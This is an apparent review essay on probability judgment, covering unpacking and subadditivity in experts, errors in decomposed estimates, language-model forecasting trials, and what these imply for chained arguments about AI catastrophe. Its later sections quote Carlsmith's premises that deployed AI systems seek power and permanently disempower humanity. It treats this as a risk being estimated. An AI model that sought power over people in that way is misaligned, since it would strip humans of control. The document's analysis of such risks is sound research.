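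The other experts' smaller sums do not show that they judged the crisis better. Someone convinced that it was bound to end peacefully will assign almost no probability to any violent ending, however finely a researcher divides the possibilities, so their probabilities will add up to about 1 even if they are wrong.

Tetlock and Lebow offer two interpretations of the effect. The first is that unpacking corrects hindsight bias. People who know how an event ended tend to think it had to end that way, and working through the ways war could have started may restore some of the uncertainty that existed at the time. The second is that unpacking leads experts to give too much weight to too many scenarios.

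The sums don't show which reading is right. Suppose an expert gives peace a probability of 0.90 and the six violent endings a total of 0.48, for a sum of 1.38. The true chance of war might have been 0.48 if hindsight inflated the figure for peace, or 0.10 if the scenarios inflated the figure for war. Both corrections bring the sum to 1, and because the crisis of October 1962 happened only once, we can't check which is closer to the truth.

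Unpacking also weakened the correlation between the experts' general theories and their judgments of what could have happened, from 0.61 to 0.27. The share of the variation in judgments that theories could account for therefore fell from about 37% to 7%. This was an improvement if the experts had been applying their theories too rigidly, but if the theories were sound, the vivid scenarios led the experts to give too little weight to what they knew.

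When the same person answered both questions in succession, the sums were close to 1. Experts who have just written down the probability of peace or war apparently notice that the two should add up to 1. This makes their answers coherent, but they could achieve that by lowering either one.

Tetlock and Lebow's studies are the closest match to AI forecasting among the studies of experts. Historical experts and AI forecasters both judge unique events that could unfold in many ways, and both groups hold competing theories and have few similar cases to count. However, the historical experts already knew the outcome. If unpacking raises estimates of a future AI catastrophe, it cannot be correcting hindsight bias, although it might still correct a failure to imagine how things could go wrong. Tetlock and Lebow also split violent endings into alternatives joined by "or", so their results do not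 show what happens when experts estimate the probability of a chain of premises.

### Traders and lawyers

The physicians and historical experts lost nothing by giving incoherent answers, but professional options traders price uncertain outcomes for a living and can lose money if they misjudge probabilities. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked such traders to price bets. When the traders knew the probabilities, their prices matched the expected value, which for a 30% chance of $100 is $30. When the outcome depended on future stock prices, so that traders had to judge the probabilities themselves, their prices violated expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

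An event added more to the price of a bet when it made an impossible win possible, or a possible win certain, than when it only made a win more likely. Fox and colleagues attribute this to subadditive probabilities. Suppose a stock can end the month in a low, middle or high range, and a trader gives each range 40%. If the trader's probabilities for complementary events add up to 100%, "low or middle" gets 60%, because "high" gets the other 40%. A bet that pays $100 if the stock ends low is then worth $40. Extending the bet to the middle range adds only $20, but extending it to the high range as well adds another $40, because the trader is then certain to win.

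The traders knew how to use a probability once they had one. Their errors came from the probabilities they had to judge themselves, which suggests that skill with numbers is not enough to prevent subadditivity. A forecaster who correctly multiplies the probabilities of an argument's premises may still make similar errors in judging each one.

Attorneys also estimate probabilities when they advise a client on whether to settle a case or go to trial. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, found bias in all six of their studies of attorneys, which covered personal injury and other civil wrongs, child custody and antitrust. The first three tested whether probabilities for two complementary outcomes add up to 1 and whether those for a longer list of outcomes add up to more than 1. The fourth and fifth tested implicit subadditivity, the effect of naming an outcome's parts within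 one question.

The attorneys showed implicit subadditivity, even though Hadjichristidis and his colleagues had repeatedly failed to find it in lay people. The attorneys' legal expertise evidently did not prevent the effect, possibly because a lawsuit can end in many ways, some of which even a lawyer can easily overlook.

In the sixth study, decisions about a settlement offer shifted toward rejecting it when the ways the client might win were described in detail, and toward accepting it when the ways the client might lose were described in detail. Opposing lawyers who each go through their own side's ways of winning could therefore both reject a settlement that would have suited both clients.

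### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies train their analysts in procedures meant to prevent biased judgment. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely. Because the table puts all the hypotheses side by side, it might be expected to keep analysts from neglecting some of them.

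Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just trained in ACH and had to use it. The other half used whatever approach they liked. All the analysts read about a person from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Two tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The analysts knew 12 facts about the person, such as age group and language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe.

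Each analyst estimated the probability that the person belonged to each tribe, then the probabilities that the person was friendly and that the person was hostile. The table shows the average sums, all of which should be 100%.

| Sum | No set method | ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Four tribes | 154% | 177% |
| Friendly and hostile | 98% | 95% |

These results match support theory's predictions, with almost no error for the pair and a large excess for the four tribes. The same analysts gave both sets of answers on the same page, so the excess does not come from comparing different people. The excess was larger in the ACH group, but that difference could be due to chance.

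Since the person must belong to one of the tribes, the four probabilities should average 25%, but they averaged about 39% without ACH and 44% with it. ACH did help analysts recognize which facts were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings of the facts had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of each fact's usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the group without ACH. Mandel and colleagues criticize ACH for scoring only the evidence against each hypothesis.

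The analysts' results limit what we can conclude from the historical experts who gave coherent answers to two questions in succession. The analysts answered six questions in a row, and only their probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up correctly. People may easily see that those two should add up to 100% but find it harder to keep a running total across four tribes. Reminding people of the total would not solve the problem. The Stanford doctors knew that their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the longer list still halved their estimate for gastroenteritis.

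This study is a better test of training in analysis than of knowledge of a subject, because the analysts had an average of only 14 months' experience and the tribes were invented. Mandel had earlier found a larger unpacking effect among undergraduates, but the tasks were too different to credit the analysts' training for the difference. The undergraduates forecast terrorism, either as a whole or divided into attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by others, and the probabilities for the parts added up to 2.4 times the probability for the whole. The analysts' probabilities for the tribes added up to about 1.6 times those for the two larger groups without ACH and 1.9 times with it.

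People's probabilities don't always add up to 100%, even when there are only two possible answers. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a series of such problems, and their two probabilities totaled well under 100%. Brief training improved their performance by teaching them to draw trees that divide a population into numbers of cases, much like the 1,000 futures in the three-step example about AI.

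### Experts who get quick feedback

None of these groups clearly resisted the unpacking effect. The closest to an exception is in poker, where each probability has an exact answer and players see the results of thousands of hands. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) compared novices, occasional players and experts on questions about poker and on an equivalent task with urns. Groups and individuals with more accurate estimates also had more coherent ones.

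Earlier studies had often found no such relationship, which some psychologists took as a sign that coherence matters little in practice. Zhu and colleagues looked for the relationship in a larger sample, and their model, which resembles the Bayesian sampler, can account for both the old and new results. In such a model, recalling more cases would make a person's estimates more accurate and more coherent, so experience could improve both.

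The poker study did not compare packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event, so it is only indirect evidence about unpacking. It is consistent with the stock index experiment, in which the MBA students relied less on splitting probability equally for the index they knew better. Poker players can also learn from their mistakes in a way that historians of the missile crisis and AI researchers cannot. AI researchers' survey answers also change with the wording of the question.

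## Whether estimates built from parts are more accurate

When probabilities are inconsistent, at least one must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Forecasters can use inconsistencies to improve their estimates, as in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), but most unpacking experiments only show that the inconsistencies exist. To test whether splitting an event into parts makes estimates more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers or enough forecasts to score against later outcomes.

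### Quantities with known answers

Most of the evidence concerns quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions each, such as how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. About half answered directly. The others estimated the parts: the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs each owner used and the share of film that was color. Simple arithmetic then gave the total.

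The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of five. In one group of students, the median error for the film question was a factor of 21 for direct estimates and 2.1 for estimates built from parts. Across three groups, splitting the question gave a larger median error in only one of 13 comparisons.

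Splitting helped most with the questions students knew least about. Their direct estimates of the number of American families were already within a factor of about 1.4, and splitting hardly changed that. Students also estimated how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. Splitting cut the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. The improvement was large, but the estimates were still too far off to be useful.

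All these students received a ready-made list of parts. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own parts did slightly worse on two problems than 11 who received a list, though the difference could be due to chance.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps only with very large numbers that people are unsure about. They first reexamined an earlier study that MacGregor had co-written. For six quantities above ten million that people disagreed on widely, splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities with little disagreement, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

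They then ran a new experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table shows the average error factor for each.

| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
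| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| US auto accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, and the reduction was statistically significant for three of them (area, accidents and wheat). It increased the error for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe this as roughly a 20-fold improvement for large quantities and a 458% increase in error for small ones, but they calculated both figures by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing one error factor by the other gives smaller averages: splitting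 cut the error about 4.7-fold for large quantities and about doubled it for small ones. The increase for small quantities also depends heavily on the question about Argentine immigrants, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit.

That question shows how splitting can go wrong. The answer is only 2,800, but splitting required people to estimate the population of the United States, a nine-digit number. Their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of about two, and the other parts must have added most of the remaining error. When people answered directly, the 75th-percentile estimate was 10 times the 25th-percentile estimate. With splitting, it was almost 140 times as large. For world wheat production, splitting reduced the same ratio from about 2,000 to 8.

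Splitting mainly prevented very large errors. Across all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of split ones came within 10% of the true value. People expected to succeed far more often than that with either method, although those who split were slightly less overconfident.

### How errors accumulate

When someone multiplies several estimates, the errors multiply too. Let e₁ be the first estimate divided by the true value of that part, e₂ the same ratio for the second part, and so on. On a logarithmic scale the errors add:

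log(product / truth) = log e₁ + log e₂ + … + log eₙ

Suppose a quantity is the product of four parts, and people are typically off by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error on the log scale grows with the square root of the number of parts. With four parts it doubles, so the product is typically off by a factor of 2², or 4. If every error goes in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2⁴, or 16.

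Whether splitting an estimate into parts helps depends partly on how accurate the direct estimate is. If direct estimates are typically off by a factor of 10, splitting helps when the errors in the parts are independent and hurts when they all go in the same direction. If direct estimates are off by a factor of only 3, splitting hurts in both cases.

Most real cases lie between these two. If s is the typical error of each part on the log scale and r is the correlation between any two of the errors, the typical error of the product is

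s × √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

If four parts are each typically off by a factor of two, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their product is typically off by a factor of about 9. That is barely better than a direct estimate that is off by a factor of 10, even though people know each part far better than the whole.

Errors in the parts can easily be correlated. In the 1975 study, students estimated American tobacco production partly from the share of people who smoked cigarettes and how many each smoker smoked per day. Someone with an exaggerated idea of how much Americans smoke would probably overestimate both. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors, and recommends splitting an estimate only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the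 whole.

The same arithmetic applies to a chain of probabilities. Six steps that each have a true probability of 0.8 multiply to 0.26. A forecaster who puts each step 10% too low, at 0.72, gets 0.14, and one who puts each step 10% too high, at 0.88, gets 0.46. These small errors on each step make the second estimate more than three times the first.

Probabilities also can't exceed 1, so an estimate for a step with a true probability of 0.9 can be at most about 11% too high, but it can be too low by any factor. Very large errors on likely steps can therefore only lower the product of the estimates.

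### From quantities to yes-or-no events

Forecasters often split questions about events in the same way. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* advises them to break a big question into smaller ones, estimate each independently and recombine the answers. In a chain of premises, each probability still has to be conditional on the earlier steps.

Some evidence suggests that splitting helps with probabilities for unknown quantities. Hora, Dodd and Hora studied these in 1993, and MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting was more accurate for three quantities, all with at least eight digits. One was the 1986 sales of Long's Drug Stores in Hawaii. This fits the pattern for large numbers, but people were estimating quantities, not whether an event would happen.

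A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues found little research on when splitting a forecast into parts makes it more accurate, and only a few studies that used a control group. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their summary. In one controlled study, people forecast a series of numbers more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, they did better when they judged the effects of several simultaneous events one at a time. The reviewers warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgments tire people out.

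Neither task closely resembles multiplying the probabilities of six premises, a point made in the forum post. There are good reasons to doubt that the results for quantities carry over to probabilities. The largest gains came from replacing a huge unfamiliar number with smaller or better-known ones, whereas a probability lies between 0 and 1. A person who answers 30% can be wrong by a factor of 90 only if the true probability is about 0.3%. The parts of a quantity are also often facts that people know roughly or can look up, such as the number of people in an average family. The probability that governments will regulate a technology, given that companies have built it, is not such a fact, and may be harder to judge than the argument's conclusion.

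Scoring is harder as well. The area of the United States shows how wrong each estimate of it was, but a single event that happens doesn't show whether 30% or 60% was the better forecast. Researchers need many events to tell two methods apart. The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each of 70 questions, splitting some at random and not others. That would take less than six hours, but nobody appears to have published such a trial with people. (Critics of multiplied estimates argue that they reliably come out too low, but that argument rests mostly on reasoning and not on trials.)

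One older study did test probabilities. In two experiments described in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either directly or by way of a related event. If A is the statement in question and B is the related event, the second method combines three answers:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

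Answers built this way were more accurate and varied less when students retook the questionnaire. This was partly because the combination reduced random error and partly because it made extreme probabilities less common.

But this formula takes a weighted average, whereas a chain multiplies probabilities. Suppose a traveler estimates a 50% chance of rain, a 70% chance of a late flight if it rains, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Together, these give a 50% chance of a late flight. If each of the three estimates has an independent random error of about 10 points, the combined figure has an error of about 8, because averaging cancels some of the error. A chain of three steps, each with a probability of 0.8 and the same 10-point error, gives a product of 0.51 with an error of about 11 points. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression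 for comparing the random error of direct and recombined estimates.

Averaging over more scenarios doesn't always improve a forecast either. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyzes forecasts made this way. Earlier analyses had assumed that people estimate each part equally well no matter how many parts there are. Without that assumption, splitting is always worthwhile in some cases, never worthwhile in others, and in still others helps only when the number of scenarios is near the best one.

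### Trials with language models

Language models can answer hundreds of questions with and without splitting them into parts, which makes trials much cheaper to run. These trials usually report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions and compared 37 kinds of instruction with a plain request for a probability. Three of the instructions concerned splitting a problem into parts. "Event Decomposition" raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.007, "Fermi Estimate", named after the practice of building rough estimates from simple parts, raised it by 0.008, and "Time Decomposition" lowered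 it by 0.008. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.011, so the results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The models were weak forecasters by current standards, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

Some more elaborate instructions made the forecasts less accurate. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning raised the score by 0.030. In a second study with six models, a prompt written by superforecasters raised it by 0.023. That prompt asked for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements, then for the odds of the event if each statement were true, and finally for an overall judgment. It did not ask how likely the related statements were, so the model could not have used the formula for conditioned assessment to combine its answers.

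A later trial was more favorable. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question given those results. Its Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them (lower is better). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

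Even if the gain is real, splitting the question may not have caused it. The model with sub-questions also had more research, some of it two days newer. It used the sub-question forecasts as background for a single judgment and didn't multiply them.

The gain came entirely from calibration, which is how closely probabilities match the frequency of events. Gemini became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. Without the sub-questions, the models in the study overestimated how often events would happen. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while about 29% of the events happened. The sub-questions may simply have led Gemini to give lower probabilities, which a forecaster could do without splitting a question into parts.

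Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, did require a calculation. Their system first estimates a base probability, usually from a statistical model. It then lists other factors and multiplies the odds by a number for each one. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a base probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 1.5, the odds become 0.75, a probability of about 43%.

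With GPT-5.4, this system scored 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for an agent that searched the web, weighed the evidence in prose and chose a number. On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.0870 and 0.1028. In both comparisons, the system and the agent differed in several ways, including how they searched. A test on 37 events was meant to isolate the effect of the calculation. The full system scored 0.0764, a version that combined the same kinds of factors in prose scored 0.0815, and one that did not check whether factors overlapped scored 0.0824. With so few events, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

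Still, the last comparison is consistent with errors accumulating when factors are multiplied. If two factors both reflect the same piece of news, multiplying them counts the news twice. In stock forecasts that Cao and colleagues examined after the event, GPT-5.4 also overstated the size of factors much more often than it understated them, and these errors build up when several factors point the same way. But the system splits the evidence for an event rather than the steps that lead to it, so its success is little evidence about the accuracy of estimates built from chains of premises.

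*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) provides the closest test of a chain. It uses invented situations in which every question has an exact correct probability, so forecasts don't have to be scored against a single outcome. In some of the questions, a claim is true only if all its parts are. One involves a publisher, an author and the subjects of the author's books, with reports from sources of varying reliability. The correct probability that the publisher publishes the author is 0.487, and if it does, the probability of the whole claim is 0.939. Multiplying the two gives about 0.46, the correct probability for the whole claim.

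Potash asked seven models for the overall probability and for the probability of each part in separate conversations, then combined the parts by formula. Across 130 comparisons per model, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases. Splitting reduced the average error slightly for three models and increased it for the other four. About 40 of the 130 comparisons were two-step chains, and the rest were weighted averages like the one for the late flight, so even splits that used averaging did not generally help. This may be partly because the models already answered many of the questions almost exactly, which left little random error to cancel.

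The models differed most when their direct and combined answers were far apart. In those cases, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. On claims made up of several parts, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its combined ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. In the older studies that Tversky and Kahneman summarized, people's direct estimates of conjunctions also tended to be higher, like Haiku's.

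The prompt contained every fact the models needed, so this experiment could not test whether splitting a question could help forecasters by showing them what to look up. It tested only whether forecasters with fixed information are more accurate when they answer in parts, and these models usually were not.

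## What the findings predict for a chain of premises about AI

Few trials have tested chains, so psychological experiments are the best guide to whether a product estimate is likely to be too high or too low. The classic experiments on unpacking used diseases, pets and car faults rather than premises about AI, so applying them to a chain requires inference. The direction of the error also depends on whether forecasters give each step a probability and multiply, or read all the steps and give one probability for the whole chain.

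### Steps as a list of escapes

In the three-step example, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the world can escape catastrophe at the first step (0.20), the second (0.24) or the third (0.28). Listing the steps to catastrophe therefore also unpacks the alternative, "no catastrophe", into sub-events.

Support theory then predicts that the list will make catastrophe seem less likely. Suppose catastrophe has a support of 40 and "no catastrophe" has 60, which gives catastrophe a judged probability of 0.40. If the list makes a reader think of more ways to avoid catastrophe, and support for "no catastrophe" rises to 90, the probability falls to 40/130, or 0.31. A list of routes to catastrophe should have the opposite effect. If it raises support for catastrophe from 40 to 60 and leaves "no catastrophe" at 60, the probability rises to 0.50.

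The table counts escapes in the same way for the six premises of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which all concern the period before 2070. For each premise, it gives Carlsmith's probability, conditional on the earlier premises, and the number of futures out of 1,000 that escape at that point.

| Premise | Probability | Futures that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that can plan and understands the value of power becomes feasible | 65% | 350 |
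| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 130 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 312 |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 73 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 81 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 3 |

Catastrophe happens in the remaining 51 futures, or about 5%. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument as six ways to avoid catastrophe, and also as a shorter chain with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Both versions imply a risk of about 5%. But he had tried to make his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so this agreement doesn't show that other people would give similar estimates for every version.

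Someone who estimated the overall probability of each escape separately would probably overestimate the small ones, since few people would put the last at 0.3%. In the noise model, with a misreading rate of 0.05, the average estimates for the six escapes would add up to about 115%, which exceeds 100% even before catastrophe is included.

Such an excess can't appear in a product estimate, because the probability of catastrophe and the implied probabilities of the escapes always add up to 100%. Forecasters who overestimate the total probability of the escapes therefore underestimate the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster overestimates the chance of failure at each step of the three-step chain by a fifth, using 0.24, 0.36 and 0.60 instead of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The estimated probability of catastrophe then falls from 0.28 to 0.19.

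However, support theory does not imply that forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the premises will make this mistake. Each premise is a question with two answers, such as whether people stop the AI systems or fail to, and the theory doesn't favor either one. The possibility that a premise is false gains support only if something brings to mind more ways it could be false. A long report that argues for each premise may instead add support to the premises.

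### Lists of routes to catastrophe

Chains seem to be more common than lists of routes in public argument about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed 1,943 conclusions that speakers reached when discussing AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and only 6.1% rested on more than one chain of reasoning. But when an author lists many routes to catastrophe, the experiments suggest the list can inflate the estimated risk.

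Suppose there are five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 2%, so the total risk is 10%. With the same noise as before, people asked directly about the total risk would estimate it at 14% on average, but their separate estimates for the routes would add up to 34%. If the same risk were divided into ten routes of 1% each, the estimates would add up to 59%, even though the longer list may contain no new information. Routes can also overlap, as when an AI system both starts a war and releases a pathogen, and adding their probabilities then inflates the total further.

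The evidence for this kind of inflation is strong when people estimate the probability of each route separately. When they judge a whole list at once, they often underestimate the overall probability. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people 12 spinners, which are discs with a black sector and an arrow that spins. On average, people estimated a 0.67 probability that at least one arrow would stop on black, but their estimates for the individual spinners implied a probability of 0.996.

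When an argument lists a dozen ways AI could go wrong, readers who estimate each probability and add them up will probably overestimate the total risk, while those who form one overall impression may underestimate it. Including unlikely routes could even lower the overall estimate, since Carlson and Yates found that people often rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone.

### Answers that lean toward one half

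Each step in a chain usually has two possible answers, so the equal-share formula and the noise model both predict that estimates will shift toward one half. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 for each of six steps, the product is 0.53. With a weight of 0.3 on one half and 0.7 on the evidence, the estimate for each step is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78, and the product falls to 0.23.

The loss grows with the number of steps. If the author had divided the same conclusion into three steps of 0.81, the product would have been 0.37. With twelve steps of about 0.95, it would have been 0.08.

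If the steps are unlikely, the same shift raises the product. When the evidence supports 0.2 for each of six steps, the forecaster gives each one 0.29. The product is then about 0.0006, which is still tiny but about nine times too high.

A weight of 0.3 is plausible for people without special knowledge. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed 29 students marbles from five boxes and asked how likely the next marble from each box was to be solid instead of striped. The average answers were 0.83 and 0.82 for two boxes with 95% solid marbles, 0.71 for a box with 80%, and 0.32 for one with 20%. These answers correspond to weights between about 0.27 and 0.40. The students had just seen the marbles drawn, so people might lean further toward one half on premises about AI, which they know less well. But some students may have mixed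 up the boxes, which would also pull the averages toward the middle.

The effect appears to be small for Carlsmith. He could not have given the last premise 95% if he had put a weight of more than 0.10 on one half, even if he were certain of it. If he used a weight of 0.10 for every premise, his view of the evidence supported a product of 5.6% instead of 5.1%. The difference is small because some of his answers are above one half and others are below it, so the errors largely cancel. He may have given one half more weight for other premises than for the last.

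The shift toward one half may have raised the product for the superforecasters who assessed the same argument. Their median for the fifth premise was 5%. Someone whose evidence supported 2.6% would have answered 5% if they gave one half a weight of just 0.05, and that change to the fifth premise alone would have nearly doubled the product. The shift therefore cannot explain why their product was so low.

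The effect also shouldn't put pessimists at much of a disadvantage in debate. *Why They Disagree* found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. If a listener gave each premise a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.9 and multiplied, the extra 0.38 of a premise would make the pessimists' product fall by about 5% relative to the optimists'. Most listeners probably don't multiply, and premises in a conversation are not always steps in a chain.

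### Routes that the chain leaves out

A chain covers only the futures in which all its premises hold, so Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. If the chain fails in 949 of 1,000 futures, this addition means that catastrophe happens in only about 1% to 2% of those 949.

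The fault-tree experiments suggest that people tend to add too little for missing routes, since participants moved too few cases to the catch-all. This is only an analogy, because Carlsmith had listed some of the missing routes, while the participants had to think of them unaided. He also deliberately excluded catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking by AI, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so his 5% doesn't cover all the risk from AI.

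*Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a broader point about published risk estimates. If a report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, X, its figure applies only if its argument, A, is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

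When an argument gives a larger estimate, doubt about whether it is sound can lower the overall risk. If an argument gives a risk of 28%, has an 80% chance of being sound, and would leave a risk of 5% if it were unsound, the overall risk is about 23%. If the product of the premises is correct, adding a route to the outcome that the premises leave out can only raise the total. Carlsmith's doubts are of the kind that can lower the estimate. He feels that his picture is "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

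A direct estimate by definition covers every route to the outcome, but a forecaster can still overlook some of them. If the direct estimate and the chain of premises miss the same routes, the two answers may agree and both be too low.

### Far-fetched examples

The experiments with atypical examples suggest an exception to the effect of listing steps or routes. If people think mainly about the examples they read, weak examples can displace stronger ones they would have thought of themselves. Suppose people judge the probability of "a catastrophe caused by AI-built nanorobots, AI-controlled weather or some other AI failure". If the failures they would otherwise have considered have a support of 40 and "no catastrophe" has 60, the judged probability would have been 0.40. If the listed examples displace those failures and have a support of 25, it falls to 25/85, or 0.29.

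Listing far-fetched ways to survive should have the opposite effect. If an author says that humanity might survive because every government bans computers, or for some other reason, readers may conclude that survival is unlikely.

Both predictions apply only when people give one number for the whole list. If they instead estimate each route separately and add the estimates, even 1% for each far-fetched route will raise the total. Weak examples may therefore lower or raise an estimate, depending on how the survey asks for it.

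### One number for the whole chain

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) tested how people judge events made up of several steps by asking them to choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman describe the study in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. One bet paid out if a person drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew seven red marbles in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, returning the marble after each draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although it had a 0.48 probability of winning and the first had a 0.50 probability. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag in which 10% were red, which had a 0.52 probability of winning.

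Tversky and Kahneman attribute both choices to anchoring. People start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust enough for the other six. They therefore overestimate the chance that every step will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

The errors were larger when Fischhoff asked for numbers. People estimated the probability that three spinners would all stop on black. When each spinner had a 0.5 probability of stopping on black, the average estimate was 0.34, but the correct answer was 0.125. When each had a 0.25 probability, the average estimate was 0.13, but the correct answer was 0.016. Only 22% of people always kept their estimate for all three at or below the probability for the least likely spinner. Those who usually did so still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

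Fischhoff also drew the same overall probabilities as sectors on single spinners, and people judged these more accurately. This comparison directly tests an "and" split, and splitting raised the estimates. Some participants read that the three spinners stood for steps toward harm from a toxic landfill: the chemicals leak, a person is exposed to them, and the person falls ill. They overestimated the combined probability by similar amounts whether they or someone else was at risk.

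This landfill chain closely resembles a chain of premises about AI, except that people could see the probability of each step on the spinners. The experiments in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) partly address this difference. They used both repeated and unique events, with and without causal links. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led to overestimates.

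More experience with the steps may not help much. In Nilsson and colleagues' experiment, the students also estimated the probability of drawing particular marbles from two boxes. Their average estimate was 18 points too high after one round of sampling and 17 points too high after a second, although they became better at ranking the combinations from least to most likely. In a second experiment, memory aids for the probabilities of the single draws reduced the overestimation.

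For most participants, a weighted average of the two probabilities predicted the answers better than their product did. An average can't fall below the least likely step, however long the chain is. Someone who averaged six steps, each with a probability of 0.9, would give the whole chain 0.9 instead of the product, 0.53.

These results conflict with the prediction that listing the steps to catastrophe makes it seem less likely. Perhaps people who read what must happen do not automatically think of each step as a point where catastrophe could be avoided. The experiments on compound events are the better guide to how a reader will estimate the overall probability after seeing the steps, because they tested chains of events. They suggest that the estimate will be too high unless the reader multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

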